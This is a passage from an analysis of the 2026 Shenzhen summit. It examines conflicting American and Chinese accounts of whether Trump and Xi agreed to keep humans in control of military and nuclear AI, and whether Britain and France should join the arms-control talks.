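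Trump's remarks were vaguer and did not single out military uses. He told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi agreed it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). Frudd quotes him telling Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and announcing "joint guardrails" at a press conference the next day. In his APEC speech, however, he said that the United States opposed globalist regulation of AI and would not allow it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). He may see no contradiction if he objects to rules from international bodies but not to an understanding between two presidents.

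### The Chinese account

Xinhua published China's readout on the afternoon of the meeting. In its one sentence on AI, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention military decisions. It presents the sentence on AI as Xi's view rather than a joint position, although it records that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. In Trump's part of the readout, the only related mention is of cooperation on "super intelligence", which is listed with farm products and energy.

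The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated the general line about human control the same day, according to ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Xi had already used nearly the same words at the White House in September, when he called for AI to develop "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026)).

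In November 2024, by contrast, Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House on human control of nuclear use. If Xi made a comparable commitment in Shenzhen, his government chose not to publish it.

That silence does not amount to a denial, since Xinhua published its readout a day before Bessent spoke and such summaries leave out a great deal. What Bessent described is also close to what China had already said in its 2025 white paper and at the Security Council in September, so Xi could have agreed with Trump on this point without changing China's position.

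American descriptions of China's position on AI have not been very reliable. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was, but Xi then stood beside him and asked for human control of AI. A president or a Treasury secretary may sincerely take a general remark by Xi as agreement to something more specific.

We think Trump and Xi probably discussed the point, and that Xi probably said something compatible with Bessent's account. But treating this as a commitment on the level of the Lima sentence would be a mistake. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail and had received no answer when it published. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. China has still not confirmed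 the understanding as of early December.

### Three powers or five?

Leaving Britain and France out of the talks makes a text on AI only slightly easier to negotiate, because they have not been the obstacle. Both promised broad human control in 2022, and their objections in the General Assembly and at the Review Conference concerned other governments' texts. Russia, which objected to the AI wording in 2026, and China, which refused the five-power talks, could each still block a text in a group of three.

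The leaders' attention is a more substantial advantage. The five leaders have never met through the P5 process, but the three presidents met in Shenzhen and signed a single text. They could easily have added the Lima sentence to it, since all three governments have affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in some form. There is no report that anyone suggested it. Trump may not see AI as a subject to discuss with Putin. He told reporters on 20 November that no other country was close to the United States and China in AI. That is true of the technology, but it does not make Russia's nuclear command systems any less dangerous.

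Leaving out Britain and France would probably make the text narrower. They are the governments most likely to insist that it cover the steps that inform a decision, as they did with the United States in 2022. Without them, the United States would have to defend the broad wording alone against China and Russia, which have never accepted it. It gave up that wording in Lima, where it had only China to persuade.

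Their absence also creates a political problem. European allies met in Berlin on the day of the summit to show support for Ukraine, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", comparing Shenzhen to the 1945 conference where the American, Soviet and British leaders settled much of postwar Europe's future. Putin rejected the comparison. The Straits Times reported that smaller countries feared the three men wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence.

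The declaration gave them reasons to worry besides who was invited. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thought its most interesting part was the attack on international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said. A government that depends on those courts would find it hard to welcome a sentence on AI in the same document, even if it agreed with that sentence. The sponsors could avoid this problem by issuing the sentence separately.

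Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation on nuclear war positive but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". For AI, the most useful action would be for the three governments to set a date for their dialogue and begin it with the Lima sentence. Agreeing to that sentence would commit Russia to the principle alongside China and the United States for the first time. Britain and France could then join without changing their policies, and the five could take the text to the other NPT members. Starting with all five would be fairer to Britain and France, but China and Russia have been least willing to agree to anything new in that forum. Russia may refuse the sentence in either group, but a meeting of three would make that clear sooner.
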